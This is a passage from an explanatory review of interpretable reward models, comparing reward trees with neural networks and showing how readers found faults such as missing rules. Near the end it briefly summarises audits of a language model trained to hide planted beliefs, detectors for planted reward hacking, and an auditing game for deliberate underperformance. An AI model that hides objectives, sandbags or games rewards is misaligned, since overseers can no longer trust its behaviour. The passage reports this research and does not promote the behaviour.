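Kalra and Brown's method needs no list of hand-made features, but the reader must work out what each question in the tree means. Some recent work tries to obtain named features with less manual effort. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes the reliance of earlier tree methods on hand-made features as a limitation and addresses it using models that process both images and text, though it applies them to policies rather than rewards.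 For language models, *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) builds the reward from named attributes such as helpfulness and correctness.

Labellers could also help to find missing features. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people record a reason with each preference, and the reasons help to train a neural network reward model. If labellers for a reward tree kept explaining that the robot had driven at a person, and no feature recorded who approached whom, the designers would know to add one.

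## How much accuracy a readable reward model gives up

A reward tree with 20 leaves can give only 20 different rewards, while a neural network can give a different reward to every step. Researchers measure how much this restriction reduces accuracy by fitting both kinds of model to the same preference labels and comparing them. The reduction they find depends on the task and on how they measure accuracy.

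### Four measures that can disagree

When people provide the labels, the only direct measure of the model's accuracy is the share of labels it predicts wrongly. Three more measures are available when an oracle provides the labels, because researchers know its true reward.

| Measure | What it compares | Perfect model | Useless model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong preferences | Predicted and actual labels | 0 | 0.5 |
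| Reward correlation | Learned and true reward at each step | 1 | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Order of trajectories by learned and by true return | 1 | 0 |
| Oracle regret ratio | True returns of agents that use each reward | 0 | 1 |

Rank correlation here means Kendall's τ, which is the number of trajectory pairs the model orders correctly minus the number it orders incorrectly, divided by the total number of pairs. A model that orders 90 out of 100 pairs correctly scores (90 − 10) / 100 = 0.8.

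The oracle regret ratio measures how much performance an agent loses by training on the learned reward. Bewley and colleagues define it as

ORR = (G_oracle − G_learned) / (G_oracle − G_random)

Each G is a median return under the true reward. G_oracle is the return of an agent that uses the oracle's reward directly, G_learned that of an agent that uses the learned reward, and G_random that of an agent that acts at random. If these returns are 80, 68 and −20, the ratio is 12 / 100 = 0.12. If a robot acting at random kept running into people and returned −920, the same loss of 12 points would give a ratio of 0.012. Comparing ratios from different tasks is therefore risky, because the ratio depends heavily on how bad random behaviour is.

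A reward model can predict every preference correctly and still train a useless agent. Suppose the true reward gives the delivery robot one point for each parcel it delivers, while the learned model gives it one point for each parcel it picks up. Three recorded runs, with 3, 2 and 1 parcels, each have two steps, a pickup and then a delivery. The true rewards are 0 then 3, 0 then 2, and 0 then 1. The learned rewards are 3 then 0, 2 then 0, and 1 then 0. Each run has the same return under both, so the model gets every preference right and its rank correlation is 1, but its reward correlation is −0.75. An agent trained on this model has no reason to deliver anything. If neither it nor a random agent ever delivers a parcel, the regret ratio is 1.

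Other errors do no harm. Suppose four runs have true returns of 10, 3, 2 and 1, and a reward model scores them 10, 1, 2 and 3. The model orders three of the six pairs wrongly, which is no better than guessing, and its Kendall rank correlation is 0. But an agent that finds the best run still gets the highest true return, 10.

The same pattern holds more loosely for real reward models. For each task, Bewley and colleagues mapped 30 learned models by how similarly the models ranked trajectories. Models farther from the oracle on the map tended to produce worse agents, with exceptions.

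### Trees against networks in three flying tasks

The most direct comparison of reward trees with networks comes from these flight simulations. In the Follow task, the agent turns onto a second jet's straight path and flies in formation with it. In Chase, it pursues a jet that manoeuvres at random. In Land, it approaches a runway.

The Follow oracle is a weighted sum of three features: the distance to the other jet, the closing speed, and the angle between the two jets' upward directions. The Chase oracle rewards staying upright, keeping 20 units from the other jet, and pointing at it, and subtracts 100 for every step spent below an altitude of 50. The Land oracle has 15 terms, four of which are penalties that apply only past a threshold.

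Each model learned from 1,000 labels on 200 flights, and the team ran every combination of task and model ten times. The trees had about 20 leaves. The network had three layers of 256 units and more than 70,000 weights. The planning agent and the method of choosing pairs stayed the same. In the table of regret ratios, "tree" means a tree grown by counting wrong labels, and "variance tree" means one grown by the older method.

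| Task | Result | Network | Tree | Variance tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | Median of 10 | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| | Best of 10 | −0.010 | 0.057 | 0.158 |
| Chase | Median of 10 | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| | Best of 10 | −0.051 | −0.011 | 0.065 |
| Land | Median of 10 | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |
| | Best of 10 | −0.030 | 0.011 | 0.010 |

The later aircraft paper by Bewley and colleagues (2023) reports the same 18 figures. The two papers evidently describe the same set of runs, so the second is not a replication.

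The networks lost almost no performance in any task. The median tree lost 12% of the gap between oracle-trained and random performance in Follow, 4% in Chase and 5% in Land. The medians are a safer guide than the more favorable best-of-ten figures, because picking the best run requires the true reward, which a designer working with human labels would not have.

A negative ratio means that the agent did better with the learned reward than with the oracle's own. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may be better shaped, giving the agent more useful signals along the way. This is plausible for an agent that plans only ten steps ahead. Regret therefore depends on the agent as well as the reward model. When the team used Follow to test an agent that learns by trial and error, the variance tree seemed to do best in short runs and worst in long ones.

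Follow and Land were the two tasks on which the trees predicted preferences better than the networks. But that comparison used the labels the models had learned from, and the tree-building algorithm picks each question by counting errors on those same labels. For a more neutral test, the team used the oracle's reward to generate 200 extra flights per task, varying how hard the planner searched so that the flights ranged from nearly optimal to barely better than random. On these flights, the trees generally matched the oracle's rewards and rankings more closely than the variance trees did, and the networks were sometimes slightly closer still.

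Plots of 500 flights from the best agent of each kind show details that the ratios miss. In Follow, the tree-trained agent's flights were almost indistinguishable from those of the network-trained agent. (In describing this result, the 2022 paper gives the tree's ratio as 0.158, but its table lists that figure for the variance tree.) In Chase, the tree-trained agent performed well on average, with a ratio of −0.011, but it violated the most important safety rule by dropping below the safe altitude in 8 of the 500 flights (1.6%).

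### Why the simplest reward cost the most

The gap between the median tree and the median network was 0.12 in Follow, which has the simplest oracle, 0.07 in Chase, and about 0.04 in Land, which has the most complex oracle. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the gap may narrow as the true reward becomes more complex and nonlinear, but say this needs further experiments.

A tree may struggle to represent a linear reward because each leaf gives a single constant value. Suppose the true reward falls by 1 for every metre between the robot and its destination, over a range of 100 m. A tree with four leaves covering equal distances gives rewards of −12.5, −37.5, −62.5 and −87.5. Its errors reach 12.5, and a robot 20 m from its destination gains no reward by moving to 5 m away. Dividing two features into four ranges each takes 16 leaves, and three features take 64. By contrast, a penalty for flying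 below an altitude of 50 takes only one split.

The three tasks do not isolate this effect. The Land oracle has more thresholds than the Follow oracle, but it also has more slopes to approximate, because 11 of its terms have no threshold. The tasks also differ in their movements, their starting positions and the performance of a random agent, which sets the scale of the regret ratio. A similar trend is reported for the correlations, which do not depend on that scale, but three tasks are still very few. Both papers call the idea a hypothesis in their results but state it more firmly in their conclusions. A proper test would keep one task fixed and change only the oracle.

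### Fewer labels and wrong labels

The oracle in the main experiments never made a mistake, which no human labeller could match, so the team repeated the comparison under worse conditions, with five runs for each setting. They cut the number of labels or flights, added random errors, and made the oracle give less weight to the early part of each flight.

Both kinds of model lost little performance with a quarter of the labels (250) or a quarter of the flights (50), and hardly improved with more than the original amounts. About 20% of the labels could be wrong before performance dropped significantly. Networks still outperformed trees in most cases, but the gap usually shrank as conditions got worse, except in rank correlation under random errors.

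These random errors followed the Bradley–Terry formula, so most of them occurred when the two flights had similar returns. This oracle picks the worse flight 27% of the time when the returns differ by an amount equal to the temperature, but only 5% of the time when they differ by three times that amount. A person who misunderstands a task can consistently misjudge even flights that differ greatly. The oracle that neglected early steps did make a consistent error, but only of one kind.

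### Results with human labels

Bewley and Lecue tested their original method in a survey where 62 participants compared recorded behaviour from four simulated tasks. The budget was about 600 labels per task, or roughly an hour of human time. Agents trained on the resulting trees did well in a spacecraft landing game and a pendulum-balancing task, scoring only slightly below agents whose trees came from oracle labels. The method failed in the maze described earlier and in a driving task. The participants' ranking of how hard the tasks were to judge predicted which ones the method would work on.

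Something about the human labels led to the two failures. When an oracle labelled the same recordings, the driving agent matched one trained on the original reward and the maze agent came close. The problem with the human labels could have been mistakes, disagreements between participants or different ideas about good behaviour.

One participant also gave live feedback while agents learned the maze and the landing game. In the first runs, the program stopped updating the tree after 100 attempts. The agents did well under the learned reward but then gradually got worse under the true one. In a second run of each task, the same number of labels were spread over more of the training, and the agents performed almost as well as one trained on the original reward. The better timing of the labels probably helped, but with one person and two runs per task, some of the difference could be due to chance.

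None of these results shows how much accuracy a readable model gives up. Bewley and Lecue compared their agents with agents trained on the original rewards, not with agents trained on a network that had learned from the same people. They show that a readable model can work with human labels, but a network might have done better or failed in the same places.

### Soft and hard outputs in differentiable trees

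Part of the accuracy lost with a differentiable tree can come from using its hard output, which is easier to trace than its soft output. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* compares both outputs with neural networks.

The next table covers the games with handwritten digits. Its trees have interpolation leaves, which learn a reward between two limits. The table gives the share of 25,000 new preference labels that each model predicted correctly, and the agent's return as a percentage of the best possible.

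| Game | Measure | Soft tree | Hard tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 to 3 | Correct preferences | 96.5% | 94.1% | 99.2% |
| | Return | 98.1% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Digits 0 to 9 | Correct preferences | 90.8% | 81.8% | 92.4% |
| | Return | 97.3% | 92.9% | 97.7% |

With ten digits, an agent trained on the soft tree's rewards did almost as well as one trained on the network's. Switching to hard outputs raised the share of wrong predictions from 9.2% to 18.2%, but the return fell by only 4.4 percentage points. With just the digits 0 and 1, the hard output of a tree with one question gave 100% of the best possible return, slightly more than the network's 98.2%.

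The type of leaf mattered more than the choice between soft and hard outputs. With multi-class leaves, which select from a list of permitted rewards, returns fell to 71.7% for the digits 0 to 3 and 79.6% for 0 to 9 with both outputs. Part of the drop in performance in any comparison can therefore come from a poor design that another readable tree would avoid.

Kalra and Brown also tested CartPole, a game in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. Agents scored an average of 190.9 with soft outputs, 200 with hard outputs and 156.3 with a network. The network's average is low partly because three of its ten agents lost during training what they had learned. But all the learned rewards failed when the cart started near the end of its track. Testing only from the usual starting position would have missed this weakness in both kinds of model. From near the end of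 the track, the averages were 8.8, 7.7 and 20.7, in the same order, while agents trained on the true reward scored 172.

Trees did worse on two Atari games. Kalra and Brown compared them with T-REX, a deep network that learns rewards from ranked behaviour, by training ten agents on each reward. Some of the trees had the penalty for uneven branching described earlier. The table gives the mean score and, in brackets, the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the results.

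| Reward model | Breakout | Beam Rider |
|---|---|---|
| Soft tree | 20.2 (12.8) | 237.2 (94.9) |
| Hard tree | 50.0 (16.6) | 189.4 (64.1) |
| Soft tree with branch penalty | 83.5 (29.3) | 39.9 (30.2) |
| Hard tree with branch penalty | 51.5 (15.0) | 107.6 (7.6) |
| T-REX network | 58.3 (48.9) | 323.1 (254.9) |

No tree matched the network's interquartile mean score in either game. In Breakout, the best tree had a higher mean score than the network because a few very high scores pulled up the tree's average.

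Kalra and Brown base their view that hard outputs hurt training on complex tasks, possibly by giving the agent too few signals to learn from, on these scores. Soft outputs had the higher interquartile mean in three of the four pairs, but the higher mean in only two. Every tree's standard deviation exceeded its mean, so this evidence is weak. The loss was more consistent in the digit games.

### Choosing a size with a penalty per leaf

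Designers can also trade accuracy for readability by raising the per-leaf penalty used in pruning. The program keeps the tree with the lowest total when wrong labels and leaf penalties are added together. Suppose pruning produces trees with 20, 8 and 3 leaves, which make 120, 135 and 190 errors on 1,000 labels. The program keeps the 20-leaf tree if the penalty is 1 per leaf, the 8-leaf tree if it is 5, and the 3-leaf tree if it is 20.

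| Leaves | Errors | Total with penalty 1 | Total with penalty 2 | Total with penalty 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 120 | **140** | 160 | 360 |
| 8 | 135 | 143 | **151** | 231 |
| 3 | 190 | 193 | 196 | **226** |

The penalty is the number of extra errors that the designer will accept to remove one leaf. Going from 20 leaves to 8 adds 15 errors, or 1.25 per leaf removed. Going from 8 to 3 adds 55 errors, or 11 per leaf removed. Any penalty between 1.25 and 11 therefore selects the tree with 8 leaves. Because this range is so wide, 8 is probably a natural place to stop.

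Some trees would not be selected at any penalty. If the sequence also contained a tree with 12 leaves and 132 errors, that tree would beat the 8-leaf tree only when the penalty was below 0.75, and the 20-leaf tree only when the penalty was above 1.5. A designer who wants the most accurate tree with at most 12 leaves should look through the whole sequence instead of relying on a penalty.

The penalty's effect also depends on its units. Bewley and colleagues used a penalty of 0.005 per leaf. Their formula counts errors, but their graphs show errors as a share of all labels. If the penalty applies to shares, then with 1,000 labels it equals five errors per leaf and would select the 8-leaf tree in this example. If it applies to counts, it does little more than break ties between trees with the same number of errors. They used the same value for all three tasks and note that tuning it for each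 one might have improved performance.

Counting errors on the labels used for fitting also makes large trees look more accurate than they are. If the 20-leaf tree made 150 errors on 1,000 new labels and the 8-leaf tree made 145, the smaller tree would be more accurate. The count also doesn't distinguish between kinds of errors. If all 15 extra errors in the smaller tree concerned robots passing too close to people, few designers would accept them in exchange for a tree with 12 fewer leaves.

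### Whether the loss is necessary

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate. She argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful, structured features. One of her examples is a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences that predicts re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system used in American courts. She adds that people who can read a model can find and fix problems in their data, which may make the next version more accurate.

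She also argues more generally that, for many problems, a large number of different models fit the data almost equally well, and that a set that large is likely to include a readable one. Finding it may take more computing and more expert work than training a network.

The aircraft results fit this argument fairly well. The 30 features had clear meanings, and the trees came close to the networks in Chase and Land even though the search was greedy and the penalty was not tuned for each task. A better search might close some of the remaining gap. The experiments also favoured readable models because no important feature was missing. A missing feature would also hurt a network given the same list, but a network could use the raw flight data instead.

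The trees did worst on Follow, even though its features were meaningful and its reward was simple. The Follow oracle is itself a readable model, a weighted sum of three features, so the loss came from using a tree to represent that sum rather than from requiring a readable model. Bewley and colleagues had excluded linear models because such models cannot express complex rewards, so the comparison left out the readable model best suited to this task.

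Rudin's claim about structured data does not cover the Atari games, because pixels are not meaningful features. The trees used for those games also had far less capacity than the network, so the results do not separate the accuracy lost by using a readable form from the accuracy lost by using a small model. The digit games show that trees can do well on images when a few visual differences determine the reward.

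Unlike the classifiers in Rudin's examples, a reward model must guide an agent through training as well as predict correctly. Two reward models can fit the labels equally well and still produce very different agents, as the parcel-pickup example shows. The large set of well-fitting reward models may well include a readable one, but the designer still has to check what an agent would learn from it. Kalra and Brown describe a related tension between gradual rewards, which help an agent learn, and simple rewards with few distinct values, which are easier to read. A readable model could therefore match a network's predictions and still train an agent that performs somewhat worse.

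## Finding a wrong objective by reading the model

A designer may accept a slightly worse agent in exchange for a readable reward model, hoping to find the model's faults before an agent acts on them. Several papers on reward trees report faults that researchers found by reading the trees. Some were visible in the tree alone. To find others, the researchers also used the recorded behaviour behind the tree, or the true reward, which a designer working with human labels would not have.

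### A tree for chasing a jet

Bewley and colleagues analysed one tree in detail, the best of the ten they had grown for the Chase task by counting wrong labels. It has 17 leaves. The oracle that labelled the flights gave each step a reward of

−(|distance − 20| + 10 × aiming error + 5 × roll + penalty)

The aiming error is the angle between the jet's nose and the direction of the other jet, and roll is the jet's sideways tilt. The penalty is 100 below an altitude of 50 and 0 otherwise.

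The tree uses all four features, mostly in the right direction. For example, leaves with a smaller aiming error have higher rewards. It also has the altitude threshold of 50, with a low reward below it.

The tree gets the distance wrong. The oracle's reward peaks at 20 units and falls on either side, but the lowest distance in any of the tree's questions is 43.3. Its distance questions therefore treat 43 units, 20 units and 1 unit alike, although the oracle subtracts 23 points at 43 units and 19 at 1 unit. An auditor would probably worry most about the short distances, because nothing in the distance questions penalizes the agent for flying into the other jet. Bewley and colleagues suggest that too few of the labels depended on this difference, and that a program that chose its comparisons more carefully might have detected it.

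The tree also uses features that the oracle ignores, such as closing speed, which is how fast the gap between the jets is changing. Bewley and colleagues see this as a sign of causal confusion, in which a model rewards something that merely accompanies what the labeller wants. But they add that using these features may help the agent, since a lower reward for falling behind is a useful early signal. The agent that used this tree scored slightly better than one that used the oracle's own reward, so the faults did no visible harm on average.

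Over all the recorded steps, the tree's rewards had a correlation of 0.903 with the oracle's, but one leaf mixed ordinary steps with several that the oracle scored far lower. Bewley and colleagues suggest splitting this leaf, perhaps at an altitude of 50. That would help only if the path to the leaf does not already check for low altitude. A condition applies only to the steps that reach it, but a reader who finds "altitude under 50" somewhere in a tree can easily mistake it for a general rule.

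### Tracing a leaf to its labels

Another leaf in the Chase tree, number 13, holds only one step, which comes from flight 77. There are no other steps to average, so the leaf's value is that trajectory's estimated return divided by its 20 steps.

Flight 77 was the eighth best of the 200 flights, but at that moment the other jet was more than 73 units away. The leaf therefore gives a bad position the average reward of an excellent flight. An agent that could hold this position for 20 steps would earn flight 77's whole estimated return. An auditor can suspect such a leaf without knowing the true reward. If the program prints the number of steps and trajectories beside each leaf, the auditor can start with the leaves that have the least data.

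A reader can continue the trace to the preference labels, as with the low-altitude leaf described earlier. All 49 relevant labels went against the low flights, which the paper's examples identify as numbers 18, 21, 47 and 48.

Some of the 49 labels are more informative than others. The oracle preferred flight 43 to flight 21 and flight 56 to flight 47, even though 43 and 56 also had low estimated returns. These preferences are stronger evidence against low altitude than a preference for a flight that was good in every respect.

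The trace shows which labels produced a value, but not why the labeller gave them. A jet that flies too low may also tilt too much or lose sight of its target, so any of these faults could explain the label. In this case, the oracle's formula confirms that altitude mattered. With human labels, an auditor would have to ask the labellers or collect comparisons between flights that differ in little except altitude.

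The same structure can explain the score of a single flight. Flight 191 passes through four leaves in its 20 steps. Its reward rises over the first 16 steps as the jet closes to between 43.3 and 73 units, then drops sharply when the jet falls below an altitude of 50. Bewley and colleagues summarize this in a short indented text that lists the rules active at each stage.

### A missing rule in CartPole

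The CartPole tree in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* is missing a rule about the cart's position. The true reward is 1 for each step on which the cart is within 2.4 units of the track's centre and the pole is within 12° of upright, and 0 otherwise. Kalra and Brown recorded an agent taking random actions for 200 steps at a time, and an oracle compared the recordings. Random actions usually topple the pole long before the cart reaches the end of the track, so the oracle's labels contained little information about position.

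The tree has three questions and four leaves. Each question depends on only two inputs, so Kalra and Brown could draw it as a heatmap, with a colour for every combination of cart position and pole angle. The heatmaps show that small pole angles lead to a reward of 1. None has a clear boundary at the ends of the permitted track.

The missing rule explains why agents that started near the end of the track scored so low. Agents trained on the same tree did well from the usual start near the centre. Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment because the agent behaves well under familiar conditions and gives no sign that its reward is wrong.

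A missing rule is harder to notice than a strange one. In CartPole, the reader has to know already that the cart's position matters, and then look for a question about it. This is easy to check because both inputs appear on every heatmap. In the Chase tree, a reader would have to work out which of the 30 available features are absent and decide whether any of them should be there.

Kalra and Brown also found faults in their trees for two Atari games, using the synthetic traces described earlier. In Breakout, a player scores by hitting bricks with a ball. The tree gave higher rewards to screens with more bricks missing, and Kalra and Brown found no evidence that it recognised when the ball hit a brick. Bricks disappear when the ball hits them, so an agent can still appear to pursue the right goal.

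The tree for Beam Rider gave a reward of 1 to screens where a shot was about to hit an enemy ship and 0 to screens where it had just hit one. The screen flashes yellow when a ship explodes. Kalra and Brown found that it also flashes yellow when the player loses a life, and they concluded that the model had learned to give the flash a low reward. The agents they trained moved to one end of the screen, stayed alive and never fired.

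The flash may not explain this behaviour, however. Agents trained on the T-REX network also did not fire, and both kinds of model had learned from the same recorded games, so the cause may lie in those recordings. Testing the flash explanation would require correcting the reward for a hit and retraining the agents.

### Comparing a tree with the agent's behaviour

Bewley and Lecue used the tree to find out why the driving task failed with human labels. In this task, a car had to reach a goal that appeared in a random place. The tree's first two questions look sensible, giving the highest reward within 1.16 units of the goal and a smaller positive reward within 5.84 units. Farther away, the tree penalises the car for leaving a narrow horizontal strip around its starting height. Inside the strip, it gives a higher reward when the car is facing away from the goal, at an angle of more than about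 2.15 radians (123°).

The rule about the strip came from the recordings. The car always started in the middle of the strip, facing right. Goals on the right were easier to reach, so in most of the successful runs the car drove straight ahead. The labellers liked those runs because the car reached the goal, but the tree also rewarded staying in the strip.

Bewley and Lecue then counted how often the agent visited each leaf over 1,000 episodes of training. By episode 50, it had learned to avoid the two leaves with negative rewards. After that it mostly settled for moderate rewards, and its visits to the goal leaf peaked around episode 700 before declining. Episodes 950 and 975 were both in the top 10% under the learned reward, so both would have looked like successes from the total reward alone. The car reached the goal in episode 950, but in episode 975 it drove straight ahead although the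 goal was behind it.

They also read the trees from the two tasks in which one person gave live feedback. In the first maze run, the area with the highest reward extended beyond the food, and the agent sometimes stopped just outside it. In the first landing run, the tree rewarded a height near zero at any speed, and the agent hit the ground too fast. The second runs, which spread the labels over more of the training, corrected both faults. The highest-reward area in the maze no longer extended beyond the food, and the landing tree penalised any descent faster than 0.55.

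In these two tasks, the agents' falling scores under the true reward had already revealed a problem, and the trees helped to explain it. Bewley and Lecue learned new trees instead of editing the faulty leaves, so the runs do not show whether a reader could have repaired the originals by hand.

### Reading neural reward models

A neural network has no list of questions, so an auditor has to infer its rule. Michaud and colleagues did this for the grid game in which the network gave a reward whenever no goal block was visible. The network received one image from before the agent's move and one from after. The researchers calculated how much a small change to each pixel would alter the reward, and found that pixels in the second image had by far the larger effect.

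This was surprising because the agent covers the goal block when it reaches it, so the correct rule has to use the goal's position in the first image. The researchers guessed that the network only checked for a goal in the second image, and they confirmed this with images they had made by hand. When they put many goals on the grid, the output even became negative.

A test on Atari games blurred one region of the screen at a time and recorded how much the model's reward changed. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the score display usually mattered most. It changes as soon as the player scores, so the network could detect a reward without learning about the rest of the game. In Breakout, the score display changes one step too late to be useful, and the position of the ball usually mattered most.

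This finding suggests that the Seaquest reward would fail without the display. When the researchers removed it, the network's output became much noisier for Seaquest but stayed the same for Breakout. They then trained agents with and without the display. The table gives the agents' scores under the true reward.

| Game | Score display | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Learned as share of true |
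|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| | Removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

Removing the display lowered every score, including those of agents trained on the true reward. Relative to those agents, agents trained on the learned reward for Seaquest did better without the display than with it. There are too few results to show that removing the display helped, but there is no sign of the expected failure. Michaud and colleagues conclude that their methods detect changes in a reward but don't show which changes affect the agent. They also warn that the methods can miss faults and give engineers a false sense of security.

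*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) turns this kind of inspection into a series of questions. A tester picks a recorded state, and the program shows its reward there, with a weight for each feature as the explanation. If the tester rejects the explanation, the program shows one from another reward function that fits the same data, and the tester chooses the better of the two. The program then updates its reward function and the process repeats.

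Suppose every dog in a set of driving recordings is with a person. The recordings fit both a rule to stop for people with dogs and a rule to stop for people or dogs. If the program gives "dog" a low weight when it explains one of these scenes, the tester can see that the car may not stop for a dog on its own. The tester doesn't have to think of that situation in advance.

The method works best when the reward is a weighted sum of features. The gradient, which measures how the reward changes with each feature, is then the list of weights, so one fully correct explanation determines the reward function. Choosing between two explanations gives less information. In an idealised case with random explanations, each choice halves the remaining possibilities on average, so seven choices remove about 99% of them. Mahmud and colleagues used 64 choices for weighted sums and 256 for neural networks in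 their experiments.

Some forms of explanation can make the result worse than giving no explanation. A saliency map shows the size of each feature's effect but not its sign, so weights of −5 and +5 look identical. In one task, saliency maps showed that lava mattered but not whether the agent should seek it or avoid it. In the dog task, agents trained with feedback on saliency maps lost an average of 15.6 points, compared with 4.2 for agents trained without explanations and 2.0 for the best possible policy. The paper reports no human participants, and its analysis assumes the tester always gives correct feedback.

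### Rewriting a reward in a simpler form

Michaud and colleagues' Atari results show that two very different sets of rewards can produce similar behaviour. Jenner and Gleave use this by searching for the simplest potential-shaped version of a reward before anyone reads it.

Suppose an agent must go from state 1 to state 2 and then to state 3, where the episode ends. The first step earns a reward of 3 and the second earns −2. A reader might conclude that the designer wants the first step and dislikes the second. Without discounting, shaping adds the potential of the new state to each reward and subtracts the potential of the old one. The table uses potentials of 0, −3 and 0 for the three states.

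| Step | Original reward | Added by shaping | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 to state 2 | 3 | −3 − 0 = −3 | 0 |
| State 2 to state 3 | −2 | 0 − (−3) = 3 | 1 |
| **Return** | **1** | **0** | **1** |

The return is still 1, but the reward now looks like a prize for reaching state 3.

This rewriting preserves the best policy only if the agent can't stop at state 2. If it could, going on would earn it 1 under both sets of rewards, but stopping would earn it 3 under the original rewards and 0 under the new ones. Jenner and Gleave prevent this by requiring the potential to be zero wherever an episode ends.

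Their program finds the potentials by minimising a proxy for how hard the rewards are to read. One such proxy is the mean absolute reward. In the example, the sum of the absolute rewards falls from 5 to 1. But a potential of −2 for the middle state would give rewards of 1 and 0, and −2.5 would give 0.5 and 0.5. Both also sum to 1, so this proxy doesn't distinguish between the three versions.

A second cost function measures how much the reward changes from one step to the next, and it selects 0.5 and 0.5. Each version suggests that the designer wanted something different, although all lead to the same behaviour. Jenner and Gleave recommend using several cost functions and showing the user all the results, because no single formula captures what makes a reward easy to read.

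The Chase tree's tests of closing speed also resemble shaping, so they are not necessarily a fault even though the true reward lacks this feature. A penalty for moving away from the other jet, added up over a flight, depends mainly on how far apart the jets are at the start and the end, much like shaping with a potential based on distance. The match is only approximate because the tree uses thresholds and the flights end at different distances.

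Jenner and Gleave also tried their method on mountain car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They plotted the learned models' rewards over several successful runs, before and after rewriting them. Rewriting made the curves simpler, but they were still noisy. When they shaped the true reward and applied the same method, the curves came out clean, so the remaining noise probably came from errors in the learned models. An auditor can treat anything the method can't simplify as a possible fault.

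An auditor who reads the rewritten reward can still mispredict how a real agent will behave. Shaping does not change the best policy, but it can make that policy easier or harder to learn, so an agent trained on the original reward may behave differently from one trained on the rewritten version.

### Who found the faults

The people who found the faults in these studies were mostly the authors, who had built the models and usually knew the true reward. Kalra and Brown knew before training the CartPole tree that their recordings might leave out the rule about position. Some of the faults would have been much easier for an outside reader to notice than others.

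| Fault | What a reader needs to notice it |
|---|---|
| Chase: no distance threshold below 43.3 | The ideal distance of 20 |
| Chase: a leaf based on one step | The number of steps in each leaf |
| CartPole: no rule about position | The limits of the track |
| Beam Rider: no reward for a hit | Example screens and the rules of the game |
| Driving: more reward for facing away from the goal | A general idea of the task |

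The driving example is the best evidence that reading the model can help in practice, because the labels came from people and the rule about facing away from the goal looks wrong to anyone who knows what the car is supposed to do. The distance fault in the Chase tree is weaker evidence, because 43.3 looks as plausible as 20 to someone who has not seen the oracle's formula.

The examples also can't show how often reading a model reveals a wrong objective. Each paper describes the faults its authors found, and nobody knows how many they missed. Bewley and colleagues chose the Chase tree because it had produced the best agent, and a typical tree might be harder or easier to read. To measure how often readers find faults, researchers would have to plant known faults in models and give them to readers who don't know what the faults are.

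Recent audits of language models come closer to this. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which Marks and colleagues trained a language model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as that they like chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to hide those beliefs and asked researchers to discover its objective. *Diff Mining* later applied its method to the same model and picked out words including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in another of the beliefs. The list of beliefs was already known by then, so the test was not blind. Both audits examined a language model with beliefs about reward models rather than a reward model itself.

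*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted biases in the rewards used for training and hid them from six automated detectors. The detectors examined the trained system's behaviour and had to identify the exploit and when it began. In a run that rewarded self-praise, their estimates of when the exploit began ranged from 15 steps early to 12 steps late. In a run that rewarded particular words, the estimates were 16 to 104 steps late. Most of the detectors detected the repeated word "empower", but one reported only that the answers were getting longer.

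Blind tests with people are hard to repeat because a team that has done the exercise once is no longer blind. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) had a single team look for deliberate underperformance in ten language models, so it gives no detection rate. To measure a detection rate for reward models, a study would need many separate readers, each seeing a planted fault for the first time.

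## How to test whether a person understands a reward model

A reader who misses a planted fault may have misread a rule, failed to see what behaviour the rule leads to, or not known what the agent was supposed to do. A detection rate doesn't distinguish between these failures, so a test of comprehension needs several tasks. When Sanneman and Shah reviewed earlier experiments in 2021, they found no standard test. Some researchers had asked people to predict an agent's actions or pick its best trajectory. Others had only asked whether an explanation was helpful.

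Sanneman and Shah proposed four tasks, each with its own score. They designed the tasks for reward models that are weighted sums of features, so the tasks need some changes to work for a tree.

### The four tasks

In the free-response task, participants describe in their own words how the agent makes decisions, which features it uses and which of them matter more. Researchers then turn each description into a set of statements. "The agent uses speed" is one statement, and "distance matters more than speed" is another. The score compares this set with the true one:

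FR = statements in both sets / different statements in the two sets together

In the feature sub-selection task, participants get a list of features, only some of which the agent uses. They select the ones they think the agent uses and give each a weight. The scoring formula is the same as for free response. A list is easier to score than free text, but it can remind people of features they would never have mentioned, so free response should come first.

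In the preference task, participants see several trajectories and choose the one that is best under the agent's reward. Their score is the share of correct answers. A program picks the trajectories, favouring questions whose answers are most informative.

In the best-demonstration task, participants show the behaviour that they think would earn the most, for example by drawing a route. The 2021 formula is

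BD = 1 − (G_best − G_human) / G_best

where G_best is the highest possible return and G_human is the return of the participant's demonstration, both under the agent's actual reward.

Sanneman and Shah add the first two scores to get a feature score, the last two to get a policy score, and all four to get a total out of 4. A total of 2 could come from someone who knows every feature and weight but can't predict any behaviour, or from someone who is half right on all four scores.

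In the preference task, people can get the right answer without understanding the reward model. The delivery robot's tree gives +2 for a step of normal driving, −1 for a step of near standstill, −2 for a step of speeding and −5 for a step within a metre of a person. Trajectory Y, which never goes near anyone, has a return of 8, while X makes one close pass and has a return of 7. Most people would probably choose Y without seeing the tree. A better question would compare Y with a trajectory that has nine steps of normal driving and one close pass. That trajectory has a return of 9 × 2 − 5 = 13, so it is the correct answer even though common sense favours Y. The instructions also have to make clear that participants should choose the trajectory the model scores higher, even if they prefer the other one.

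### Feature scores and policy scores

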